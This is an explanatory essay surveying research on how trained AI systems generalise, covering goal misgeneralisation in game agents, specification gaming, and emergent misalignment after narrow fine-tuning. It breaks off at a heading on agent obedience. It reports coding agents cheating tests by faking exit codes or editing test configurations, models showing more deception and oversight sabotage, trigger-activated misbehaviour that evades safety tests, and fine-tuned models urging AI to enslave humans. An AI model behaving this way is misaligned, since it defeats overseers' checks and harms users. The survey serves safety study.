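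Researchers trained 50 copies of a standard image classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The copies differed only in their random seed, the number that determines the random choices made during training. Their accuracy on ordinary test photographs was almost identical, averaging 75.9% with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's accuracy on the ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on the pixelated ones.

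Thirty copies of a larger classifier, trained on far more data, did much better on average, but their scores still differed. The spread shrank to 0.8 points on pixelated photographs but grew from 0.8 to 1.9 points on low-contrast ones.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same problem in a system meant to help clinics detect diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. They made ten versions that differed only in the random starting point of the last stage of training. Two of these versions gave about equally trustworthy probabilities of disease for the four types of camera in the training data, but their probabilities diverged markedly for a fifth type. The system's reliability for a clinic with the fifth type of camera therefore depended partly on a random number, and the usual test would not have revealed this.

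### The coin at the end of the level

An agent that has learned the wrong rule can skilfully pursue the wrong goal. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, showed this with CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left end of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earned 10 points and ended the level, and nothing else earned points. They trained the agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels, so it could not simply memorise a sequence of moves. But the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall.

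The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to a random place that the agent could still reach. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, so its skills had generalised without the intended goal. The reward was correct throughout training, since only the coin earned points. But "go right" had earned the same reward as "go to the coin", and was apparently easier to learn.

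Langosco and colleagues repeated the training with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Moving the coin in just 2% of levels greatly reduced the failure, and moving it in more levels reduced the failure further. They also made the coin invisible to measure how often an agent would hit it by accident. The agent from the original training missed a visible coin less often than an invisible one, so it may have learned something about coins. In a replication reported in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022), the agent scored nearly the same whether it could see the coin or not.

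Identifying which wrong goal the agent had is harder. The training method produces one part that chooses actions and another, the critic, that estimates future reward. Across 950 images from the game, the critic's estimates were highest near the end wall and did not discernibly depend on whether a coin was present, which suggests that the goal was to reach the wall. But when the researchers let the agent pass through the wall, it did so in all 114 runs that got that far, leaving the spot its own critic rated highest. Inspecting the critic would therefore have given the wrong answer about the agent's goal.

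Langosco and colleagues also ran an experiment much like the red-door example. They trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so its choices depended more on colour than on shape.

### Following the wrong guide

Shah and colleagues use "goal misgeneralisation" for cases where a system can still do the intended task in a new situation but behaves in a way that fits a different goal. The definition concerns behaviour, so unlike the theory of learned objectives, it does not require the system to represent a goal internally.

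One of their cases involves an agent that other researchers had built for a different purpose. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in a hidden order, and it received a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, it often had a partner that knew the order, and it learned to follow the partner. Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to the wrong sphere. The agent still followed it and did far worse than an agent that moved at random, although it could observe its penalties accumulating and so had the information it needed to stop.

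When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and achieved nothing. This is also a failure to generalise, but a much less damaging one, because an agent that does nothing coherent usually scores about zero. The agent that followed the bad guide lost so much because it was good at navigating.

### When the objective itself is wrong

In specification gaming, a system scores well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the standard example, an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course but does not directly reward progress. The researchers had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over three targets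 each time they reappeared. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored 20% higher on average than human players.

DeepMind (2020) traces the problem to reward shaping, a common technique in which designers give an agent some reward on the way to its goal so that it learns faster. If they choose these intermediate rewards badly, the best strategy changes, and the agent can get more reward by collecting them than by reaching the goal.

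The two failures can look alike from outside, but they usually differ in score. The boat scored high on its training objective while doing the wrong thing, whereas the CoinRun agent scored low once the coin had moved. The failures also need different fixes. Training the boat on more racecourses would not have helped as long as circling earned more reward than finishing, so the designers had to change the reward. In CoinRun the reward was already right, and the training levels needed to vary more.

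With chatbots it can be hard to tell which repair is needed, because people's ratings form part of the objective. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but which still gave detailed advice on shoplifting. It may have seen few harmful questions in training and learned to give an informative answer to anything, which would be goal misgeneralisation. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded such answers, in which case the objective was at fault. Shah and colleagues asked one of InstructGPT's developers, who guessed that the ratings had been inconsistent, and left the question open.

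### Coding agents, chatbots and their guards

Programming offers many opportunities for specification gaming, because developers often reward a coding model for passing automatic tests when they want a working program. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) studies this in small open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters ("reward hacking" is another name for specification gaming). The models tackled hard problems from programming contests, each with at most ten tests, and the reward depended mainly on whether the standard testing tool reported a pass. The models could cheat by making the program exit with a code that signals success, or by tampering with a file that configures the testing tool. The researchers inspected 400 submissions that their software had labelled as cheating, 200 of each type, and found that all 400 were. This check does not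 measure how often the models cheated. The researchers had also prompted some of the models, or trained them on synthetic documents first, so their behaviour may not be typical of ordinary coding agents.

Stronger models also take forbidden shortcuts, as Claude Fable 5.2 did in the small experiment on test awareness. Sometimes the tasks make cheating easy. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), an investigation of leading coding models, cites a report by the testing company Vals AI that two thirds of the coding tasks for one model, MiMo v2.6, leak the answer. A model that finds the leaked answer can get the same test score as one that solves the problem.

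It may be impossible to close every loophole. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for reward hacking in long programming tasks, cites a 2022 proof by Joar Skalse and colleagues that almost every proxy, or measurable stand-in for what people want, is hackable, meaning that raising it can make the true result worse. The theorem does not show that agents will find the loophole, or that it will matter much when they do. *SpecBench* also cites work on the EvilGenie benchmark, where language models judging the code detected cheating better than extra tests the agent had not seen. That result is useful, but using a model as the judge makes the grading depend on another learned system.

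Human raters' approval can also be a flawed proxy for correctness. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at getting them right.

Goal misgeneralisation is harder to demonstrate in a language model, because outsiders seldom know exactly what its training rewarded. Researchers can avoid this problem by supplying the examples themselves. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's Gopher ten example dialogues in which the computer asks for two unknown numbers and then does a sum. When they gave it a sum with no unknowns, 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" The instructions were to answer once all the values were known, but every example included a question before the answer.

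Agents that remember past conversations could pick up habits in a similar way. *The Memory Trap* (2026) reports that language agents overgeneralise from harmless earlier interactions. The models that mistook warnings for prompt injections in OpenAI's tests may be another case. If training against injections caused the mistake, the models applied a sound lesson in situations where it did harm, but OpenAI's comparison did not establish the cause.

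The clearest recent numbers come from a narrow system. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests classifiers that are meant to protect chatbots by detecting malicious prompts. One of them is a logistic regression, like the spam filter, but it takes the internal activity of a language model as its input instead of word counts. The researchers measured how often it ranks a malicious prompt above a harmless one:

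| Test data | Correct rankings | Wrong rankings |
|---|---|---|
| New prompts from the same datasets as the training data | 99.7% | 0.3% |
| Prompts from datasets left out of training | 91.2% | 8.8% |

The error rate on unfamiliar datasets is about 29 times higher. An attacker can write prompts that resemble none of the training data, so the second row better indicates how much protection the classifier gives, though even that row may overstate it.

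### Why good test scores usually carry over

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found that improving learned systems' in-domain scores rarely made them worse on out-of-domain data. If the systems relied mostly on shortcuts, such improvements would often have hurt. The team trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and tested each on both kinds of data. Accuracy usually fell on the out-of-domain data, but by a predictable amount. After rescaling the accuracies, the team found that the results fell close to a straight line. The table gives R², the share of the variation in out-of-domain accuracy that the line accounts for.

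| Trained on | Tested on | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes | A later re-creation of its test set | 0.997 | 1,060 |
| ImageNet | A later re-creation of its test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images from 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, in the region with the worst results | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife photographs, by models already trained on ImageNet | Photographs from other cameras | 0.881 | 66 |

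This is strong evidence that competence carries over, and the satellite and wildlife images come from real applications. Language models show a similar tendency. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) treats it as well established, so it removes the effect of in-domain performance before comparing results across out-of-domain tests.

There were exceptions from the start. For wildlife models trained from scratch, R² was only 0.536. The worst case was Camelyon17, a dataset in which a model has to find breast cancer in tissue images from a hospital that was not in the training data. Models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new one.

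Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, retrained the last layer of ten networks many times on Camelyon17 and tested each version at several points during training. Within most of the networks, versions that did better at the familiar hospitals did worse at the new one. They found the same pattern, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets. They think earlier studies missed it because they compared different types of network at the end of training, which hides what happens within each one. In these cases, a developer who follows the usual practice of keeping the version with the best in-domain score would discard the one that works best elsewhere.

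*Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) identifies one set of conditions that can reverse the line: some training labels are wrong, the data also contain a misleading feature such as the colour of a digit, and the model trains until it fits even the wrong labels. With clean labels or earlier stopping, better in-domain accuracy again went with better out-of-domain accuracy.

Averages can also hide the failures. Suppose a new diagnostic model gets four more of every hundred typical patients right than the old one, but ten fewer of every hundred patients in an unusual group. If that group makes up a fifth of all patients, the new model still gets 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 10 = 1.2 more patients per hundred right overall. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that mixing different kinds of example in this way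 can produce the straight line. According to MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, some of the best chest X-ray models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of patients at another. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* adds that many popular benchmarks leave out the changes that would expose a shortcut.

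These objections narrow what follows from Miller and colleagues' results without refuting them. A better in-domain score is a good reason to expect a better average on moderately different data, but a poor reason to expect good results for a particular group of patients or after a change that breaks a shortcut. All these studies also measure whether predictions are correct, not what a system uses its skills for. The CoinRun agent's skills carried over to the new levels, but it used them to pursue the wrong goal.

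### Repairing a failure that somebody has found

Once developers know about a wrong rule, they can often correct it with more varied training data. Shah and colleagues found that an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find it anywhere in the level. In another of their games, an agent trained on short episodes kept collecting shields after it had destroyed all the monsters. Training on longer episodes, which included periods without monsters, fixed this.

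A small amount of variety in the training data is not always enough to teach the right rule. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When they varied the cheese's position in training within a small region around the corner, the agent still headed for the corner. It relied on location until the region was quite large.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) tries to make the search for useful variety more systematic. Regret is the gap between the agent's score and the best score it could have got, and the method aims to make the largest such gap as small as possible. One of its test games rewards an agent only for opening chests, each of which uses up a key. If a level has at most three chests within reach, an agent carrying more than three keys has probably come to value the keys themselves. Checks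 like this help distinguish a wrong goal from incompetence. But the method can train only on levels that the designers' software can generate, so someone still has to think of including levels where collecting extra keys doesn't help the agent open more chests.

### Narrow tasks and general agents

Most of the systems in these experiments were narrow, and all of them used ordinary machine learning. The CoinRun agent learned the wrong rule even though its developers had given it the right reward and plenty of levels, so calling a system "only machine learning" is no assurance that it will do what it was trained for. Being narrow did limit the damage, since the worst the agent could do was miss a coin. A narrow system can also be easier to check. A hospital can test a pneumonia detector on its own patients before relying on it, and developers have a fair chance of listing what might change,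 such as the camera or the position of the coin.

A general agent's training data vary in far more ways than a pneumonia detector's, so many simple shortcuts would already have failed during training. But no dataset covers every kind of variation. Shah and colleagues imagine an assistant that learned to arrange a user's social life before Covid-19, when the user always met friends in restaurants. In the pandemic it keeps booking restaurants, and argues when the user asks for a video call. Its developers could have prevented this with a few training examples if they had anticipated a pandemic. A general agent will meet many more such changes than a pneumonia detector, and it may have more skill and wider access with which to pursue a wrong goal.

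None of the game-playing agents hid what it was doing, so researchers could see each failure and fix it. The experiments therefore support the claim that training can produce unintended goals much better than the claim that a system would conceal them. They are also weak evidence of how common such goals are, because researchers designed many of the examples to fail. Shah and colleagues, who point this out, propose taking features that stayed fixed in training, changing them one at a time, and counting how many changes lead to a wrong goal. Repeating this with larger models would show whether the share falls as systems become more general. If it does not fall, general agents should go wrong more often than narrow ones, because more of the world can change around them.

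## When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

The CoinRun agent went wrong in the game it was trained on, but further training can also change how a model behaves on tasks that appear nowhere in the training data. Companies often adapt a general model to one job by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a small, specialised dataset. They expect the model to get better at that job and otherwise stay much the same. Since 2025 researchers have found many cases in which the model's behaviour changed much more broadly.

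### Six thousand answers with a security flaw

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the best-known case, which the team first reported in a preprint in February 2025. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 synthetic programming tasks. In each one, a user asks for coding help without mentioning security, and the assistant replies with vulnerable code and no comment or warning. As expected, the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks, which the original model rarely did.

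They then asked the model eight open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. GPT-4o graded the answers from 0 to 100 for harm, and a similar grader filtered out incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original model never did. Some answers asserted that AIs should enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology or gave dangerous advice. The assistant's replies in the training data had contained only code. The rate rose to about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1, while weaker models barely showed the effect.

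Control experiments narrowed down the cause. Models did not become broadly misaligned when trained on secure answers to the same 6,000 requests, or when trained to stop refusing harmful requests. The insecure-code model usually still refused harmful requests, so it had not simply lost its safeguards. The most informative control kept the insecure code but changed the requests so that the user openly asked for a vulnerability, for example to use in teaching. The broad misalignment did not appear. Supplying flawed code for a lesson does not imply the carelessness or malice of slipping it into a trusting customer's program. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the model learns the intent its training answers imply, as well as their content.

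When the researchers asked for answers written as Python code, every insecure-code model gave more misaligned answers, including some models that had seemed unaffected. The researchers could also train a model to misbehave only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a particular word. A safety test without the trigger would miss this misbehaviour. Stopping the training early was not an easy fix, because the researchers found no clear stage at which the model had learned the narrow skill but its behaviour had not changed broadly.

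Betley and colleagues call the harmful behaviour diffuse and not directed at a goal. The experiment therefore gives little support to warnings about AI that pursues its own aim over many steps, but it undermines the assumption that training a model for one task affects only its behaviour on that task.

### Bad advice, cheating and lists of numbers

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect at OpenAI by training models on wrong advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions such as robbing a bank. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than cartoonishly wrong advice. The reasoning model o3-mini also became broadly misaligned when the team used reinforcement learning to reward it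 for inaccurate answers. Because a reward is a single number and carries far less information than a written example, Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it before this training.

Reward hacking, or specification gaming, can spread in a similar way. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) lists two studies from 2025 that found this. Mia Taylor and colleagues used harmless tasks, and Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues used the reinforcement learning that goes into production models. At OpenAI, Wang and colleagues found a milder effect in models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks. They found no broad misalignment, but they did find more deception and more sabotage of oversight, both of which are worrying in a coding agent.

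The training examples need not be harmful. In 2025, Betley and another group of colleagues coined the term "weird generalisation" for cases where a narrow habit in the fine-tuning data turns into a much broader one. Some of their datasets consist of facts that are individually innocuous but together imply a particular persona. In a related experiment, Anders Woodruff trained a model on examples in which the assistant only expresses unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and this caused some misalignment. Screening such data one example at a time would not reveal anything to remove.

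Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, went further and used data with no visible connection to the trait. They told a "teacher" model to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers such as 285, 574, 384. They kept only correctly formatted numbers and fine-tuned a "student", a fresh copy of the original model, on the sequences. The student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Numbers from a teacher without the instruction had no such effect.

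Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The teacher was a GPT-4.1 model trained to write insecure code, and the researchers excluded 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from its number sequences. About 10% of the student's answers to neutral questions were still misaligned, roughly ten times the rate in the controls. When the student trained on worked solutions to school mathematics problems instead, the rate was about 8%, even though the researchers had kept only correct solutions with no sign of misalignment.

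The transfer worked only when teacher and student started from the same or closely matched models, and Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps to explain why. Suppose one small training step changes the teacher's parameters by d. On any input, the outputs of teacher and student then differ by about Jd, where J records how strongly each output responds to each parameter. In the simplest case, where the student learns by reducing its squared error, imitation moves its parameters in the direction JᵀJd. How far this agrees with the teacher's own change is given by:

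d · JᵀJd = |Jd|²

A square cannot be negative, so the student moves either towards the teacher or at right angles to it, whatever the inputs are about. The argument applies only if the two models start from the same parameters. The theorem covers a single small step, so it gives no estimate of how much of a trait will transfer over a full training run. In the open models, preferences for some animals did not transfer at all, and nobody knows why.

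### A character, a direction or lost safety training

OpenAI's explanation is that the model has learned many characters from human text and that bad examples strengthen an unpleasant one. Wang and colleagues looked for such a character with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to a recognisable kind of text. They took the 1,000 of GPT-4o's 2.1 million features whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning on bad advice, and artificially strengthened each one. Ten of them controlled misalignment best, including one they call the "toxic persona". Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. References to a "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some of the reasoning models.

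Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models. One feature in Gemma 3 27B responds to attempts to talk a chatbot into an "evil" mode. Strengthening that feature alone produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, compared with at most 35% after fine-tuning. Strengthening randomly chosen features almost never produced misaligned answers. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that reactivating certain ones makes a misaligned model behave well again.

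This is good evidence that such features can cause misaligned behaviour. It is weaker evidence that they fully explain what fine-tuning does, since manipulating a feature may produce bad behaviour through a different mechanism. In Vetter and colleagues' experiments, the features that best induced misalignment in two of the four models failed to remove it across all three subjects tested.

They also asked where the characters come from. Among a million web pages, the features responded most to stories of villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those pages did not reliably misalign a model, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. Either the question-and-answer form or the machine-written phrasing matters. An experiment in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the form does. The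 training data were chemistry questions with answers that people had written on a public forum. The most downvoted answers induced broad misalignment, and the most upvoted ones did too, though less, so bad intent in the answers cannot fully explain the effect.

Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, proposes that narrow fine-tuning causes broad misalignment by eroding the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the whole explanation, because OpenAI's team saw broad misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had no safety training, and Betley's team saw it in a base model. Erosion may still contribute in commercial models, which do have such training.

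Another proposal is that all these models shift in the same internal direction. In 2025, Anna Soligo and colleagues extracted a "misalignment direction" from several fine-tuned models and found the directions nearly parallel, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8 (1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated). If this held generally, developers would need to monitor or remove only one direction. In August 2026, Li, Dai and colleagues tested this on more varied data in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. In the open model Olmo 3.1, the directions from medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, but those from medical advice and insecure code had a similarity of −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3%. A safeguard built from one kind of bad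 data can therefore increase misalignment in a model trained on another.

### Nearness to the training data

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation, in which a model applies what it learned to prompts that it represents as similar to the training data. Before any fine-tuning, they ran each model on the training prompts and on 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer. They measured how far the model's internal activity for each user prompt lay from its average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, they had GPT-5.4 grade how harmful the models' answers to the user prompts were.

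Prompts nearer the training data got more harmful answers. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 is a perfectly reversed order and 0 is no relation. For the same models without fine-tuning, it was −0.07. The distance was available before training, so in principle a developer could use it to decide which prompts to test most carefully.

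The correlation of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues sorted the prompts into groups of up to 20 and compared group averages, which removes much of the noise in single answers. They also reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, though other layers showed the pattern too. Zhang and colleagues made a related forecast for individual questions, also from activity before fine-tuning. It explained 20–50% of the variation in scores, which is useful but leaves at least half unexplained.

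Li and colleagues changed the form of the training data but kept its content. They rewrote medical advice and musical tastes as code, and insecure code as advice. The misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. This fits Betley's finding that code-like questions bring out more misalignment in models trained on code, and it counts against any account in which only the moral content of the examples matters.

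Li and colleagues also use distance to argue against the persona explanation. When they told unmodified models to act evil, harmfulness hardly depended on distance, with an average correlation of −0.08, compared with −0.75 for fine-tuned models on the same prompts. But the correlation under the evil instruction varied widely between models. It was +0.69 for Gemma 3 and −0.66 for Olmo, almost the same as Olmo's −0.65 after fine-tuning. With only four models, the comparison shows that an instructed character can differ from a trained one, but it doesn't rule out that fine-tuning works through a character.

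Distance from the training requests can indicate where a learned change will show up, but it can't alone explain what the change will be. The secure and insecure datasets of Betley's team contain the same 6,000 requests, so any user prompt is equally far from both, yet only the insecure answers made the model harmful. A persona feature might explain what the change is, because it could connect flawed code with praise for tyrants, which otherwise have little in common.

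Li and colleagues also found that adding a few random tokens to the end of a question could change how harmful the answers were, and that distance did not predict these changes. A direction fitted to the fine-tuned model's earlier answers predicted them better, with correlations between 0.53 and 0.75, but fitting it requires a model that has already been fine-tuned and tested.

### Two rates on one line

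In November 2026, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues asked in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* how strongly a model that learns a trait in one subject will show it in another. They fine-tuned five open models on unsafe advice about medicine or extreme sports, then tested them on subjects such as cooking and DIY repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, meaning uncritical agreement with the user. In-domain means the subject of the training data, and out-of-domain means any other subject.

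The two rates follow a simple formula, much like the one that Miller and colleagues found for the accuracy of classifiers:

probit(out-of-domain rate) = a + b × probit(in-domain rate)

The probit converts a rate into a point on the normal bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, with that share of the area under the curve to its left. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 98% becomes 2.05. The slope b measures how fast the trait spreads as the model learns it, and the constant a sets the level.

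The table is an illustration and assumes an intercept of −0.5 throughout. The slope of 0.6 is close to what the researchers found between medical and DIY advice. The last column uses a slope of 0.4 instead.

| Unsafe answers in-domain | Probit | Forecast out-of-domain, b = 0.6 | Forecast out-of-domain, b = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1.28 | 10% | 16% |
| 50% | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 90% | 1.28 | 61% | 51% |
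| 98% | 2.05 | 77% | 63% |

For the second row from the bottom with b = 0.6, the calculation is −0.5 + 0.6 × 1.28 = 0.27, and 61% of the bell curve lies left of 0.27. A company that had fitted this line and measured 90% unsafe medical answers could forecast the DIY rate without asking any DIY questions.

Mukherjee and colleagues were surprised that models of different sizes and families fell on roughly the same line for a given pair of subjects. All 14 fits that pooled the models had an R² of at least 0.9. Changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so reducing the spread in these ways also meant the model learned the trait it was trained on less well.

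Fitting known data is easier than forecasting, so they also left out each model in turn, fitted the line to the other four and used it to predict the one left out. The median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe advice, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points for both. In the illustration, if the forecast were 61%, the actual rate would often be between 50% and 70%. That is accurate enough to decide whether a fine-tuned model needs more work, but much too coarse to establish that a dangerous behaviour is rare.

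In 7 of the 50 tests on unsafe advice, the prediction was worse than the average of the left-out model's rates. The main exception was OLMo 3 7B. When it learned unsafe advice about extreme sports, the slope for medical advice was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. A developer who relied on the other four would have expected the unsafe behaviour to spread to medical advice much more than it did. Underestimating the spread would have been more dangerous, and the method doesn't rule that out for the next model.

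### Training only the last layers

Mukherjee and colleagues could change the slope by choosing which layers to train. In all 10 pairs of subjects, the slope for unsafe advice was lower when they updated only the last three of a model's dozens of layers than when they updated only the first three. They also compared models from the two groups that had almost the same rate of unsafe answers in-domain. Where that rate was at least 50%, the rate elsewhere was a median of 28 percentage points lower in the models whose last layers were trained. At low in-domain rates, the two groups differed little.

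This could help a company that wants to teach a model a narrow habit without the habit spreading. But it did not work for sycophancy, which spread almost completely whichever layers were trained. A model that flattered users about the law flattered them equally about money. Nobody yet knows why layer depth matters for one trait and not the other.

Developers can also repair a model afterwards. Wang and colleagues found that 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment caused by insecure code. But Domingues and colleagues cite 2026 work by Jan Dubiński and others in which common remedies hid the problem instead of removing it. The resulting models passed the standard questions but still misbehaved in particular contexts.

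### How much depends on the measurement

Most of these results are counts of answers that another AI judged to be bad. Mukherjee and colleagues compared two sets of grading instructions on the same 547,156 answers. Under their own instructions, 25.4% of the answers were classified as unsafe, compared with 4.3% under the stricter instructions that Betley's team had used. The line appeared under both sets, but because the rates differed by a factor of about six, any quoted rate of emergent misalignment needs a description of the grading.

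Human checks of the AI grading are sparse. When Li and colleagues graded 200 answers by hand, the rank correlation between their grades and their AI judge's was 0.60, which is moderate, though they accept it as reliable. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues argue in *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (2026) that much work of this kind is not yet solid enough to guide decisions about releasing or regulating a model. Their criticism seems right about the exact rates, but it applies less to whether the effect exists, because many teams have reproduced it with different data and models.

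A single rate also conceals what kind of harm a model has learned. Domingues and colleagues tested eight open models on 13 fine-tuning datasets and scored eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice. They excluded questions from the training subject and measured the change in each behaviour as a share of the room it had to get worse:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

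For example, a rise from 20% to 60% is a shift of 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. The table gives averages over the datasets for four of the models.

| Model | All behaviours | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 |

Gemma 4 looks nearly immune by its overall score, but not when deception is measured separately. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight original questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour. The eight models fine-tuned on insecure code, the dataset that started this research, averaged zero on those questions, yet the training shifted discrimination by 0.18.

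Qwen3.8's near-zero result may have occurred because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. Ministral's high score may partly reflect lost ability, because it also got worse at ordinary tests. The benchmark gives each model the same training recipe but doesn't ensure that they learn the narrow task equally well, so some of the differences between models could reflect different positions along a line like Mukherjee's. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so it is unclear how much chance affected the results.

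### A known trait and an unknown one

These results weaken the claim that machine learning generalises unpredictably. When Betley's team published its experiment, the jump from training on insecure code to advocating the enslavement of humanity looked arbitrary. Li's team has since shown that the harmful behaviour concentrates on certain prompts, and Mukherjee's team has shown that its rate in one subject usually tracks its rate in another. Emergent misalignment is therefore no longer good evidence that nobody can foresee anything about a trained model.

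But the forecasts are narrower than a safety argument needs. To use Mukherjee's line, a developer must already have named the trait, written questions that reveal it in both subjects, found a judge that can detect it, and trained several other models for calibration. In 2024 nobody would have fitted a line from insecure code to praise for Nazis, because nobody suspected a connection. It surprised even Betley and colleagues. The effects of the number sequences are harder still to forecast, because inspecting the data reveals no trait to put into the formula.

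Li's distance comes closer to prediction because a developer can measure it before fine-tuning, but it ranks prompts by risk and does not identify which harm to look for. The results of Domingues and colleagues show that a company calibrating its forecasts on dangerous advice could have approved Gemma 4 without noticing that it had become more deceptive.

Mukherjee's models have 7 to 14 billion parameters and Li's have 14 to 32 billion, and all of them are far less capable than the leading commercial systems. The evidence on whether size matters is mixed. Betley's team saw the strongest effect in the most capable OpenAI model it tested, while Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation to size and the smallest shifts in the two newest models. The pooled line may therefore still hold for a model like Claude Fable 5.2, or that model may be an exception, as OLMo was. All these experiments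 also measure answers to questions, and how often a model gives bad advice in conversation is uncertain evidence of what it will do as an agent with access to files and accounts.

### Forecasts made before the training run

A fair test of whether developers can foresee how narrow training spreads would begin before a developer fine-tunes a leading model on a new kind of data. Forecasters would publish the rates they expect for a list of behaviours in subjects the data do not cover. They would base these forecasts on lines fitted to earlier models and distances measured in this one. After training, a separate team without access to the list would search the model for any changes, in both conversation and agentic tasks, and people would grade a sample of the results. If most of the changes the team found were on the list and occurred at about the forecast rates, developers could claim that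 ability. If the listed rates were right but the search kept finding unlisted harms, developers could forecast only the traits they already knew to look for.

The same run could help decide between the explanations. Developers could keep distance equal by training copies of the model on the same requests in the same format and varying only what the answers imply about the assistant's intent, as Betley's team did with secure and insecure code. If activity in the persona features, measured before any testing, predicted which copies turned out harmful and in which ways, that would be strong evidence that fine-tuning works through characters. If it did not, developers would need another way to tell from a dataset what a model will learn besides the task.

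## Whether deployed systems do as they are told

The experiments on narrow training measured models' answers. An agent also edits files, sends messages and spends money, so its obedience depends on those actions too. Obedience here means staying within the instructions and permissions given by those entitled to give them. People also call software obedient when it merely executes its code or pursues an objective, but neither is sufficient here. Since late 2025 several organisations have collected cases of agents disobeying in this sense. The cases leave little doubt that agents sometimes disobey, but few of the collections show how often.

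### What developers ask for

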